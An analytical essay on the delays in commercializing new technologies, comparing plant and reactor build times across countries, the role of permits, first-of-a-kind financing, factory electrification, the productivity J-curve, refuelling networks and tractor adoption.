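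In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to buy a set quantity at a set price, as governments did for COVID-19 vaccines. The buyer pays only on delivery, so the public loses nothing if the plant never works. The developer still has to raise the money for construction, although banks lend more readily to a company that has a customer. These commitments help most when the main problem is uncertain demand, and less when the plant may run at half capacity. In a reverse auction, a related method, companies compete by asking for the least support.

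In a cost-shared demonstration, the government pays part of the construction bill whether or not the plant succeeds. This comes closest to solving the first builder's problem, since a public contribution of $445 million would cover the losses on the first four plants in the example. Governments usually want the lessons published in return. ITIF notes that this speeds up the technology's spread but may make private partners less willing to invest. Merrow and colleagues add that a demonstration leaves most of the risk in place unless it uses commercial-size equipment. Deutch (2016) proposed that a new Energy Technology Corporation choose and manage such projects, because the DOE's own projects had mixed results.

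None of these methods removes the time needed to design, build and start up each plant. At the RAND plants, detailed design took an average of 20 months, construction 24 and start-up seven, or 51 months in sequence. At that pace, four loss-making plants built one after another would take 17 years, even if the money for each were ready as soon as the previous one was running. Companies can overlap some of this work, and usually start construction before the design is complete. But Merrow and colleagues warn that designing the next plant before the first is operating probably sacrifices much of what could be learned from the first. Finance therefore accounts only for the months or years a developer with a finished design spends looking for money.

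In May 2025 the DOE cancelled 24 awards worth more than $3.7 billion, mostly for carbon capture and cleaner factories, on the ground that the projects were not economically viable. The decision follows the rival reading, that first plants struggle to find funding because they are poor investments, although the department had judged the same projects worth supporting under the previous administration. In November it lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The loan did little for unproven technology, because the reactor's design has run for decades and Microsoft had already agreed to buy its power. In defence of the small research grants, Cohen et al. (2026) cite a National Academies review which found that they stimulate innovation in energy fields where private finance is hard to obtain.

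The cement maker Heidelberg Materials opened the first full-scale carbon capture plant at a cement works in June 2025, at Brevik in Norway, with heavy support from the Norwegian state. It can capture about 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly half of the works' emissions. In the same month, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal gave up €1.3 billion in German subsidies for two hydrogen-based steel plants because it did not expect them to be profitable even with the grant. The German government had offered to share the construction cost, but the company would still have had to buy expensive energy and sell the steel every year.

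## Build speed in different countries and what it shows about permits

A company that has the money for a plant still needs permission to build and run it. Many people believe that permits delay new plants more than anything else does, and their best evidence is that some countries build much faster than others. The argument has three steps:

1. The physics is the same everywhere. Concrete hardens no faster in Shanghai than in Berlin.
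2. Some countries build the same kind of plant several times faster than others.
3. The slower countries must therefore lose the extra time to their institutions, and above all to permits.

Differences in build speed between countries don't show that permits cause delay, because know-how also differs. When the French utility EDF began its newest reactor in 2007, France had not started one for 16 years, while Chinese crews were moving from one site to the next. Institutions other than permits also affect build speed, including steady government orders, cheap loans and rules on working hours. Even where permits take longer, abolishing them saves time only if they lie on the critical path.

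### Factories in China and the West

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate how long it takes to build a new factory when demand is enormous and money is not a constraint. They expect six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, which would make the West about three to four times slower. But Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months, so the typical gap is closer to a factor of two.

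The figure for China relies partly on Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The plant was chosen because assembling cars resembles assembling robots. It was also an exceptionally fast project, so it is better evidence of how quickly a plant can be built in China than of how long one normally takes.

Western companies can be quick when they don't have to build a new plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, and they cite Ford's conversion of its Louisville, Kentucky, plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. American crews can therefore install and adjust a production line in less than a year. Permits may explain part of the remaining gap, but a refitted plant also already has walls, drains, a power connection and a workforce.

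Build times also vary within China, where national law is the same for everyone. Benchmark's *Chinese gigafactory construction timelines lengthen* reports that smaller battery makers take longer to build plants than the leading companies do. The average build time has been rising because smaller companies now account for a larger share of the construction. The leading companies are probably faster because they have more experience, although they may also get more help from local officials.

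### Tesla in Shanghai and near Berlin

Tesla built a car plant in Shanghai and then one in Grünheide, south-east of Berlin. This is one of the closest comparisons available because the company and much of the technology were the same. The Chinese dates come from Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai* (2020) and Xinhua's *1st batch China-produced Tesla vehicles delivered in Shanghai* (2019). Most of the German dates come from Staatskanzlei Brandenburg's *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik* (2022), a statement by the state premier's office.

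| Step | Shanghai | Grünheide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or announcement | July 2018 | 12 November 2019 |
| Construction starts | 7 January 2019 | Spring 2020 |
| Final environmental permit | not comparable | 4 March 2022 |
| First deliveries | 30 December 2019 | 22 March 2022 |
| Wait before construction | about 6 months | about 5 months |
| Construction to first deliveries | 12 months | about 2 years |
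| Planned output of the first phase | 150,000 cars a year | up to 500,000 cars a year |

Tesla waited about as long to start building in Germany as in China. German law lets a company build under provisional permits if the authorities expect to approve the project, the public has an interest in an early start, and the company promises to restore the site if the final permit is denied. Tesla put down €100 million as security, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Tesla's Berlin gigafactory will accelerate shift to electric cars*. The state environment agency issued 19 provisional permits, which Tesla used to build most of the plant, install much of the machinery and test it by making up to 2,000 car bodies.

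The main procedure ran alongside construction for 26 months. The Brandenburg environment ministry's *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (2022) describes an application of more than 23,700 pages in 66 binders, on which 15 authorities commented. Tesla changed its plans several times and added a battery factory after the procedure began, so the state environment agency had to display the documents again in June 2020 and June 2021 and repeat part of the public consultation. Residents and groups raised 414 objections in the first round of discussions with officials, and the total had reached 813 by the last round. Tesla submitted its final documents in December 2021 and received its permit less than three months later.

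Tesla had hoped to open in July 2021 and delivered its first cars eight months after that. If the plant had been ready all along, the permit delayed it by at most those eight months, somewhat under a third of the time from announcement to first deliveries. The delay from the permit may have been much shorter. In a letter about its machine tests, Tesla told the authorities that quality checks would have ruled out regular production at the beginning of March 2022 anyway. Tesla had a reason to write this, because it needed to show that it had only been testing the plant and had not started production illegally. It had the opposite interest in an April 2021 court brief, where it complained that German approval law was holding back the energy transition and still gave July 2021 as its target.

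Other causes also contributed. Fortune (2021) reported that Brandenburg's economy minister thought the July target ambitious and attributed it to competition with Tesla's new plant in Austin, Texas. Comparing Grünheide with the Austin plant helps show how much German law mattered. Tesla started building the Austin plant in July 2020 and delivered its first cars in April 2022, about 21 months later. That is nearly as long as Grünheide took, in a state known for light regulation. Both plants were large, opened during the pandemic's parts shortages, and were meant to make the Model Y with new methods, such as casting big sections of the body in one piece.

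The Shanghai plant began with an easier job because it assembled the Model 3, which Tesla had already learned to make in California, and at first only about 30 percent of the parts came from Chinese suppliers. Local officials also worked unusually fast. In July 2019 they set up a group to inspect each building as soon as it was finished, and Global Times' *Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai receives first comprehensive acceptance certificate* (2019) reports that the first certificate came within three days of the application, a local record. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports that it took 168 working days to go from permits to a finished plant.

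Tesla also built its second Shanghai plant quickly, which suggests that the speed of the first was not a fluke. The second plant, which makes large batteries for the power grid, took nine months from groundbreaking to operation, three fewer than the car plant, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). CCPIT's *Tesla secures major construction permit* (2024) reports that Tesla received the construction permit less than three months after signing its agreement with the local government. But the battery plant was a much smaller project, at $200 million, than the German plant, which reportedly cost €5 billion.

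### One reactor design in several countries

Reactors allow a stricter comparison because companies have built two designs, the AP1000 and the EPR, in more than one country. The AP1000 is from the American company Westinghouse, and the EPR is a larger French-German design. The dates below come from reactor profiles such as *SANMEN 1*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's main international body. The last column gives the time from first concrete, the usual start of construction, to the first delivery of power to the grid.

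| Reactor | Design | Country | First concrete | Grid connection | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1 | AP1000 | China | April 2009 | June 2018 | 9.2 |
| Vogtle 3 | AP1000 | United States | March 2013 | April 2023 | 10.1 |
| Vogtle 4 | AP1000 | United States | November 2013 | March 2024 | 10.3 |
| Taishan 1 | EPR | China | November 2009 | June 2018 | 8.6 |
| Taishan 2 | EPR | China | April 2010 | June 2019 | 9.2 |
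| Olkiluoto 3 | EPR | Finland | August 2005 | March 2022 | 16.6 |
| Flamanville 3 | EPR | France | December 2007 | December 2024 | 17.0 |
| Hinkley Point C 1 | EPR | Britain | December 2018 | not yet | 8 so far |

The first AP1000 took nine years to build in China and ten in the United States. Such a small gap suggests that American rules were not the main cause of delay. Both projects had the problems of a new design, such as unfinished drawings, prefabricated sections that didn't fit and reactor coolant pumps that failed in testing.

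The American builders also had their licence before they poured the first concrete. Vogtle's owners applied to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, in March 2008 and received a combined licence to build and operate in February 2012, so the table excludes the licensing time. Adding it would widen the gap with China by up to four years, less the time Chinese approvals took and any time the Americans used for site work while they waited. The licence still slowed construction somewhat, because the builders needed the NRC's consent to change the design it described. Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017 separately set the project back.

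The EPR shows a wider gap, with the Chinese units finishing in about half the time of the European ones. But the Finnish and French projects started first. By the time crews at Taishan poured concrete, their French partners had spent four years finding mistakes at Olkiluoto. In 2010 Jukka Laaksonen, then head of Finland's nuclear regulator, attributed the delays there to an overambitious schedule for a first-of-its-kind plant, a design that was unfinished when construction began, a shortage of experienced designers, managers who had never run such a large project, and too few qualified equipment makers (NucNet, 2023). A regulator may prefer not to blame its own rules, but most people in the industry would accept that list.

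Finland gave the plant its operating licence in March 2019, three years before it reached the grid. According to NS Energy, the regulator allowed fuel loading only in March 2021 and start-up that December. The owners then needed another 13 months of tests and repairs after grid connection, including new impellers for the feedwater pumps, before commercial operation.

At Flamanville, know-how and regulation are harder to separate. Framatome's *Flamanville 3 is France’s first generation III+ EPR* dates the repair of welds in the plant's main steam system from August 2020 to May 2023. The welds did not meet EDF's own standard, and the regulator refused EDF's request to postpone the work until after start-up. Either better welding or a more lenient regulator would have avoided the repair, so each cause's removable share is the full repair time of nearly three years.

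EDF says British regulations required 7,000 changes to the EPR design at Hinkley Point C, with 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. EDF has an interest in blaming regulators for its overruns, but if the figures are roughly right, the physical work differs between countries partly because their rules differ. In 2023 World Nuclear News' *Finnish EPR enters regular electricity production* gave 2027 as the connection date for Hinkley's first unit, but in January 2024 EDF moved it to between 2029 and 2031. EDF also said the second unit was going up 20 to 30 percent faster than the first, under the same rules and on the same site.

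### Reactors built in series

China enlarged the AP1000 into its own design, the CAP1400, and built two at Shidaowan. World Nuclear Association's *SHIDAOWAN 1A* dates construction of the first from June 2019 to October 2024, or 5.4 years. The second took about the same time (World Nuclear Association, *SHIDAOWAN 2A*). Analysts inferred the start dates from satellite images, and construction may have started up to a year earlier, so a fair range is 5.4 to 6.4 years.

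Vogtle 3 took 3.7 to 4.7 years longer to build than the first CAP1400. Sanmen 1, a first unit built under Chinese rules, was only 0.9 years faster than Vogtle 3. The other 2.8 to 3.8 years is the difference between Sanmen 1 and the first CAP1400, both built in China. This suggests that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gap in construction time between America and China reflects the country, and the rest reflects experience and a finished design. The estimate is crude. The Americans started four years after the Chinese and could learn from them, so Sanmen may understate the Chinese advantage. But the CAP1400 is larger and should have taken longer to build, so the comparison also understates the improvement within China.

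Chinese crews have been just as fast with the Hualong One, another domestic design. *Nuclear Plants Improve Performance*, a newsletter from Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, reports that Zhangzhou 1 took 61 months to build, while the seven reactors that joined a grid in 2024 took an average of 114 months. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) gives 62 months for Zhangzhou 2 and 163 months for Rajasthan 7 in India, and attributes China's speed to building standard designs in series. The US Energy Information Administration (2026) cites an average of six years for Chinese reactors finished between 2012 and 2021 and about nine years worldwide. The Chinese average includes the slow first AP1000s and EPRs.

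A first unit need not be slow if its builders have experience with similar plants. Japan connected the world's first advanced boiling water reactor, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, to the grid in January 1996, a little over three years after first concrete. Japanese companies had been building reactors almost continuously for about 25 years. Japan was a rich country with high engineering standards, yet it built the reactor nearly two years faster than the best recent Chinese projects.

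South Korea is the reverse case. Hanul 5 and 6, connected to the grid in 2003 and 2005, each took a little over four years to build. Shin Hanul 1 and 2, which are a larger model, each took about ten years and were connected in 2022 and 2023. In the meantime, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for cables and other parts, an earthquake in 2016 led to new safety reviews, and a government that wanted to phase out nuclear power took office. Korean engineers still knew how to build reactors, since they were finishing four of the same model in the United Arab Emirates. Institutions account for much of the slowdown, though the forged certificates were also a failure by the industry.

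Cost data give a slightly different picture of learning. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected construction costs for Chinese reactors from public sources, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest. Costs per watt rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. China had fewer than ten working reactors in the early 2000s and 58 by 2024, at least two and a half doublings. At a learning rate of 10 percent per doubling, costs should have fallen by almost a quarter. Safety features added after the 2011 Fukushima accident may have offset the savings.

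Liu and colleagues think costs were low mainly because China worked to make parts at home. Some Chinese components, such as tubes and cranes, cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with more domestic parts were cheaper, but the domestic share rose over the same years in which crews gained experience, so the data cannot cleanly separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues also credit stable rules, steady electricity prices and low-interest loans to state companies. South Korea used a similar approach and cut costs, whereas France abandoned a proven American design for a national one around the 1980s and its costs rose sharply.

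### Germany's gas terminals in 2022

Comparing build speed within one country before and after it suspends permit rules avoids the differences between nations. Germany had discussed terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG) for decades but never built one. It suspended some of its rules after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas deliveries. A law that took effect on 1 June let authorities approve LNG terminals without an environmental impact assessment, shortened public consultation and sent lawsuits straight to the highest administrative court. Workers had driven the first pile at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea, in early May, and the terminal opened on 17 December, a little over seven months later.

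The law helped, but the project also needed much less construction than a terminal on land. The government chartered the main piece of equipment, a ship built in Korea in 2018 that stores liquefied gas and turns it back into vapour. Workers extended an existing jetty and laid about 26 kilometres of pipeline. The terminal planned on land at Stade, with large storage tanks, also benefited from the law, but its builders started in 2024 and aimed to finish in 2027.

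Demand had changed as well. The energy company Uniper dropped its plan for a floating terminal at Wilhelmshaven in 2021 because too few customers would commit to using it while Russian gas was cheap, so abolishing the permits in 2020 would have saved no time. By the summer of 2022, the government was paying for the ship and buyers were desperate for gas, and a normal permitting procedure would probably have determined how long the project took. The delay that could be avoided by removing permits had grown from almost zero to perhaps several years in 18 months, although the old rules had not changed.

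### Chip factories in Japan and Arizona

The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building a factory near Phoenix, Arizona, in April 2021 and another in Kumamoto, Japan, a year later. Both began mass production around the end of 2024, so Arizona took about 43 months and Kumamoto 32. Japan is a rich democracy with strong environmental and labour laws, so its speed suggests that countries can build quickly without paying badly or cutting corners.

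In July 2023 TSMC attributed its delay in Arizona to a shortage of local workers who knew how to install chip-making equipment, and said it was sending technicians from Taiwan. In January 2025 its chairman, C. C. Wei, complained that every step needed a permit and that building took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He also mentioned the labour shortage and the lack of nearby suppliers. Kumamoto lies in a region that has made chips since the 1960s, so TSMC found suppliers and experienced contractors there. The Arizona plant also makes much more advanced chips than the Kumamoto plant, which requires more complicated equipment.

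We can't tell from these cases exactly how much of the delay permits caused, because the company had to obtain permits, train installers and bring in chemicals at about the same time, and any of these could have held up the others.

### Other differences between fast and slow countries

Access to land is one of several differences between countries besides physics and permits. The Chinese state owns urban land, and Tesla had the right to use its Shanghai site three months after signing the agreement. Elsewhere, rail and power lines cross thousands of private plots, which can take years to buy. Land was not much of a problem at Grünheide, however, because Brandenburg had reserved the site for industry for about 20 years and BMW had once considered it.

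Working hours also help explain the difference in build speed. Crews in Shanghai worked day and night, which German rules on noise and Sunday work make difficult. Going from one shift to three can shorten construction a great deal, but it does little to speed up some steps, such as waiting for concrete to harden. Denain and Rivière estimate that a very large car factory needs about 2,000 construction workers. A region that builds one such factory a decade has to find and train these workers each time, while a Chinese contractor can send the same teams to the next site.

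Fast building might also mean poor building, as it sometimes did with the Liberty ships. Taishan 1 shut down in 2021 for about a year because of damaged fuel rods, but investigators traced the damage to how water flowed through the EPR's core, which reflects the reactor's French-German design, not hurried Chinese work. Hidden defects can take decades to appear, so the good record of China's young reactors is only partly reassuring.

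Defenders of the permit argument can reply that some of these differences are institutional. Chinese crews are experienced because the state approves about ten reactors a year and finances them. If the American government had ordered AP1000s steadily after Vogtle, American builders would have kept their skills too. No other reactor was under construction in the United States when EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) announced the second unit. On this view, good institutions produce know-how over 20 years, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two matters more.

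The reply is reasonable, but it supports steady orders for one design more than shorter reviews. A country that halved its licensing time and then built a single reactor would still have an inexperienced crew and new suppliers, and would still make the mistakes of a first project. A country that ordered ten identical reactors under its present rules would probably face slow reviews only once or twice, because the regulator could reuse most of its work. Doing both should work best, since faster approvals make it easier to keep crews busy between projects.

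Comparisons can also mislead because people choose striking pairs, such as Tesla's Shanghai plant and Flamanville 3, which are both well-known extremes. Hardly anyone cites Rajasthan 7 as evidence about permits, although it took more than 13 years in India, where wages are lower than in China.

### Licensing and permitting reforms

Governments have nevertheless focused on approvals. In the United States, the Supreme Court told judges in May 2025 to defer more to federal agencies in challenges to their environmental reviews. That month, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC's later rule on test data from government demonstration reactors is part of the same effort and also affects fuel qualification.

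One early result is the review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC accepted the construction permit application in May 2024 and scheduled 27 months for the review. Staff finished the safety evaluation in December 2025, after about 18 months. Trump's order can explain only part of the speedup, because the review was already a year old when he signed it. The nine months saved equal about 7 percent of the time Vogtle 3 spent under construction, and TerraPower had already begun work on the non-nuclear buildings in 2024. The company will also need a separate operating licence.

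Britain's Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2025, reduces the number of times opponents can take a major project to court. A shorter planning stage would not have sped up Hinkley Point C much, because the project received planning consent in 2013 but EDF committed to building it only in 2016, after long negotiations over the electricity price and who would pay.

The European Union's Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 gives authorities 12 months to decide on smaller clean-technology factories and 18 months on larger ones, counted from when the application is complete. Tesla submitted its last documents for the Grünheide factory in December 2021, so the authorities would have met such a deadline with more than nine months to spare, even though the procedure took 26 months. A limit on official review time does not help an applicant who keeps changing the plans, and it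 may encourage authorities to call applications incomplete for longer.

Starting in 2022, the German government declared wind turbines to be in the overriding public interest and simplified approvals. Authorities approved about 14 gigawatts of onshore wind in 2024, up from less than 8 the year before. But operators put only about 3 gigawatts of new onshore turbines into service in 2024, because most newly approved projects still had to win a payment contract, order turbines and wait for a grid connection.

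## Complementary investments and infrastructure

A complementary investment is spending on the other things a technology needs to be profitable, such as chargers, power lines, retrained staff or rebuilt factories. Without that spending, the technology works and the buyer can afford it, but it earns too little. The German wind projects that had permits but no grid connection, for example, depended on someone else to invest in the grid.

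Suppose a machine costs $1 million and saves its owner $20,000 a year in an old building, or $200,000 a year in a new one designed around it. In the old building the owner earns 2 percent a year, so a loan at 5 percent would not help. In the valley of death, by contrast, a worthwhile plant lacks only funding. In ordinary slow adoption, people would gain from a product as it is but have not heard of it or do not trust it yet. We can therefore infer little about the cause from slow adoption alone, which is common. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, cites a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual use.

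### Why replacing the steam engine gained little

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David made electric motors in factories the standard example of this kind of delay. He restated the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), after a decade of debate about why computers had done so little for productivity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the engineering.

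In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling for the length of the building. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which stood in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Friction was so heavy that just turning the shafts took, by different estimates, between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

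American factories began using electric motors in about 1883. At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but the machines stayed in the same places and people worked in the same way.

In the 1890s some companies divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor. General Electric used 43 motors this way at its works in Schenectady, New York. Workers could switch off one group while the others ran, and a factory typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving was 0.1 to 0.75 percent of total cost. Many owners also kept their old shafts and engines beside the new motors, so they paid for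 two systems.

### What a motor on every machine made possible

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Unit drive looked like poor value on the power bill alone, because the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group of machines. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

Without shafts, managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Cranes could move overhead where the belts had been. Machines ran at steadier speeds, since belts no longer slipped, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a room. New factories could have lighter roofs and a single storey. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. Devine quotes an engineer's 1901 summary that output often rose by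 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. That would cut the labour and capital cost of each unit by 17 to 23 percent, far more than any saving on coal. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably describe the more successful conversions.

The delay was long, as the table shows. Its figures come from Devine, except that the 1889 share of motors is from David.

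| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of labour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Motors took about 36 years to reach half of capacity, and productivity jumped in the decade after that. Some lag would have appeared even if every conversion had paid off immediately. A technology whose adoption follows an S-shaped curve spreads fastest at the halfway point, and David notes that a cost-saving technology therefore has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it passes 50 percent adoption.

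### Why factory owners waited

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption of electric motors before the 1920s largely to old plants that were still usable, which owners would have had to scrap to get the full benefit of the motors. The share of new factories rises faster when an industry is growing. If factories last 40 years and an industry isn't growing, owners replace 2.5 percent of them a year and need 20 years to replace half. If the industry grows by 4 percent a year, new factories make up half the total after about ten years. The investment boom of the 1920s therefore sped up adoption.

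Other companies also had to change their products. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines for direct connection to a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range. Power companies needed larger stations and longer lines. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, according to David, but by 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920.

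The timing alone does not prove that redesigned factories caused the surge of the 1920s. Hourly wages in industry, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, as the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. This gave employers more reason to save labour, and they also copied Ford's assembly lines. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and a changed labour market. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, which suggests a general cause but does not identify it. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites studies that credit electrification with a quarter to a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity.

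Damron also has records of individual factories, which the national figures lack. They cover 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, during which the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Damron compared each mill before and after electrification and found that output per worker rose by 10 percent relative to mills that did not electrify. Extra machinery and power explain little of this, so better organisation of the work probably explains much of it. Mills that used only electricity were more productive than those that combined it with steam or water. This fits David's account, but this comparison does not control for earlier differences between the mills, and better managers may have been more willing to convert completely.

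In other industries, the gain was smaller among established factories that Damron could follow over time than among all factories, old and new, which would be expected if the main benefit came from building new factories. Mills with steam engines electrified sooner than mills with water wheels, perhaps because water mill owners had more invested in their dams and wheels. Lack of money may have mattered too. Corporations were much more likely to use electricity than partnerships or individual owners, although the difference mostly reflected how much capital each had invested.

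### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory takes labour, but statisticians seldom count the result as output. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. The manager takes ten of them off production for a year to rearrange the machines, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the factory has also produced a better layout. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, although the lasting improvement is only 10 percent and the work behind it was done the year before.

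In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) name this pattern after the letter J because measured productivity first dips and then rises. They studied US spending on software and computer hardware, and the unrecorded changes that went with it, such as training and new ways of working. After they counted this hidden investment, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. Their 2018 draft puts the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. Together, these figures imply that true productivity grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than official productivity between those dates. Most of the effect came from software.

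Nobody can observe the hidden investment directly, so estimates of its size depend on the model used to infer it. But other work also supports the idea that a computer costs far more than its price. David reports that owning a personal computer may cost a company ten times the purchase price, including support, training and time spent on problems.

If the dip in the J-curve exists only in the statistics, the technology is already working and the commercialization delay is shorter than it appears. If companies really produce less while they adjust, buyers have to survive the bad years, and many will put off buying. Using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found real losses among American factories that adopted industrial artificial intelligence, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Unfinished goods piled up, and the factories bought robots and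 cut staff. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average, but an average that covers only survivors makes the investment look safer than it was.

### Networks in which nobody wants to go first

A factory owner can choose to rebuild, but a driver cannot build a network of filling stations, and a company that builds one needs drivers. Suppose a car that runs on a new fuel would save each of a region's 50,000 drivers $1,000 a year, but each driver would lose time looking for fuel, worth $40,000 a year divided by the number of stations. Each station costs $100,000 a year to run, and each car brings in $200 a year, which the stations share equally.

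| Stations | Yearly cost of finding fuel, per driver | Driver's yearly gain from switching | Drivers who eventually switch | Yearly profit per station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4,000 | −$3,000 | none | −$100,000 |
| 25 | $1,600 | −$600 | none | −$100,000 |
| 50 | $800 | +$200 | 50,000 | +$100,000 |
| 100 | $400 | +$600 | 50,000 | $0 |

With 100 stations, the drivers together gain $30 million a year and no station loses money. But no driver has reason to switch while there are fewer than 40 stations, and nobody has reason to open a station while there are no cars. The region can stay without cars or stations indefinitely, although the car works and everyone can afford it.

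A company could open 50 stations at once. If drivers replace their cars every ten years, 5,000 would switch each year, and the stations would take five years to attract the 25,000 cars they need to cover their costs. By then the company would have spent $25 million and taken in $12.5 million. Rivals could then open stations of their own until the profits disappeared, so the company might never recover its loss.

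The problem shrinks if the product is useful before the network exists. Suppose drivers can charge at home and get only a tenth of their energy from public stations, so the cost of searching and the income per car both fall to a tenth. Four stations are then enough to make switching worthwhile. A company that opens five loses $1.25 million before it breaks even.

Many owners of electric cars charge at home, whereas hydrogen cars depend on filling stations from the first day. By the end of 2024 the world had almost 58 million electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, and more than five million public charging points, or about one for every 12 cars. Shell closed its hydrogen stations for cars in California in 2024, and in July 2025 the carmaker Stellantis ended its hydrogen vehicle programme, citing a shortage of filling stations, high investment costs and weak incentives for buyers. The comparison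 isn't a clean test of the network effect, because hydrogen in California also cost drivers far more per mile than petrol.

The early electricity companies got round a similar problem in several ways. Their first customers wanted lighting, so a power station had income before any factory bought a motor. Factory motors then used the same generators by day, when few people needed lamps, so the extra power cost little to supply. Factories far from a power station could generate their own electricity. In 1909 factories' own generators still supplied 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them without charge. That year, the Southern Power Company began investing in southern cotton mills, which would then buy its electricity.

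Damron found that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those 30 to 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than factories farther off. The more distant factories probably had to wait for power lines.

### The case that tractors were not late

Slow adoption needs no special explanation if the new product is not yet better value than the old one. Manuelli and Seshadri make this argument about the farm tractor, which American farmers adopted between about 1910 and 1960. The real price of a mid-size tractor was similar in the 1920s to its price in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far more tractors in the later period. Economists had attributed the slow adoption to credit shortages, uncertainty and farms that were too small. One of them, Sally Clarke, estimated that for every corn belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929,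 another should have bought one.

Manuelli and Seshadri reply that the price of a tractor is only part of the comparison with horses. Suppose a job takes ten hours of labour with horses, plus $5 for the animals, and four hours with a tractor, plus $9 for the machine. At a wage of 50 cents an hour, horses cost $10 and the tractor $11, so the farmer keeps the horses. At $1 an hour, horses cost $15 and the tractor $13. A better tractor, with a machine cost of $7 instead of $9, would have been cheaper than horses even at the lower wage.

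The paper's index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. The paper's model assumes that farmers choose the most profitable combination of tractors, horses, workers and land each year and can rent all of them freely. It also assumes that no farmer is short of credit, badly informed or stuck with an old machine.

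The model closely follows the actual number of tractors, including the slow start and the later rush. Its predictions correlate with the real figures at 0.73 for farm employment and 0.67 for land prices. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s, and the shortfall is much larger when tractor quality is held at its 1910 level instead. The model is less accurate for horses, whose numbers fall faster after 1940 than they did on real farms.

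The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's values to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960. They also adjusted general productivity so that farm output matched the actual figures over that period. That leaves mainly the path of tractor and horse numbers between those dates as a test, and they estimated how easily farmers could substitute tractors for horses from data on the same two inputs. They also averaged prices over five years, which they say partly stands in for the cost of adjusting.

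The model also takes the improvement of tractors as given, so it explains why farmers waited for better machines but not why those machines took so long to arrive. Between 1917 and 1928, 96 percent of the tractors built had wheels a fixed distance apart, which suited ploughing but not weeding between rows of corn. Daniel Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that tractors spread quickly in the few tasks they suited and reached other farms only after manufacturers made them more versatile. This supports Manuelli and Seshadri's view that farmers were not slow to adopt, and it places the delay in product development, so earlier design work would have done more to shorten it than a subsidy to buyers.

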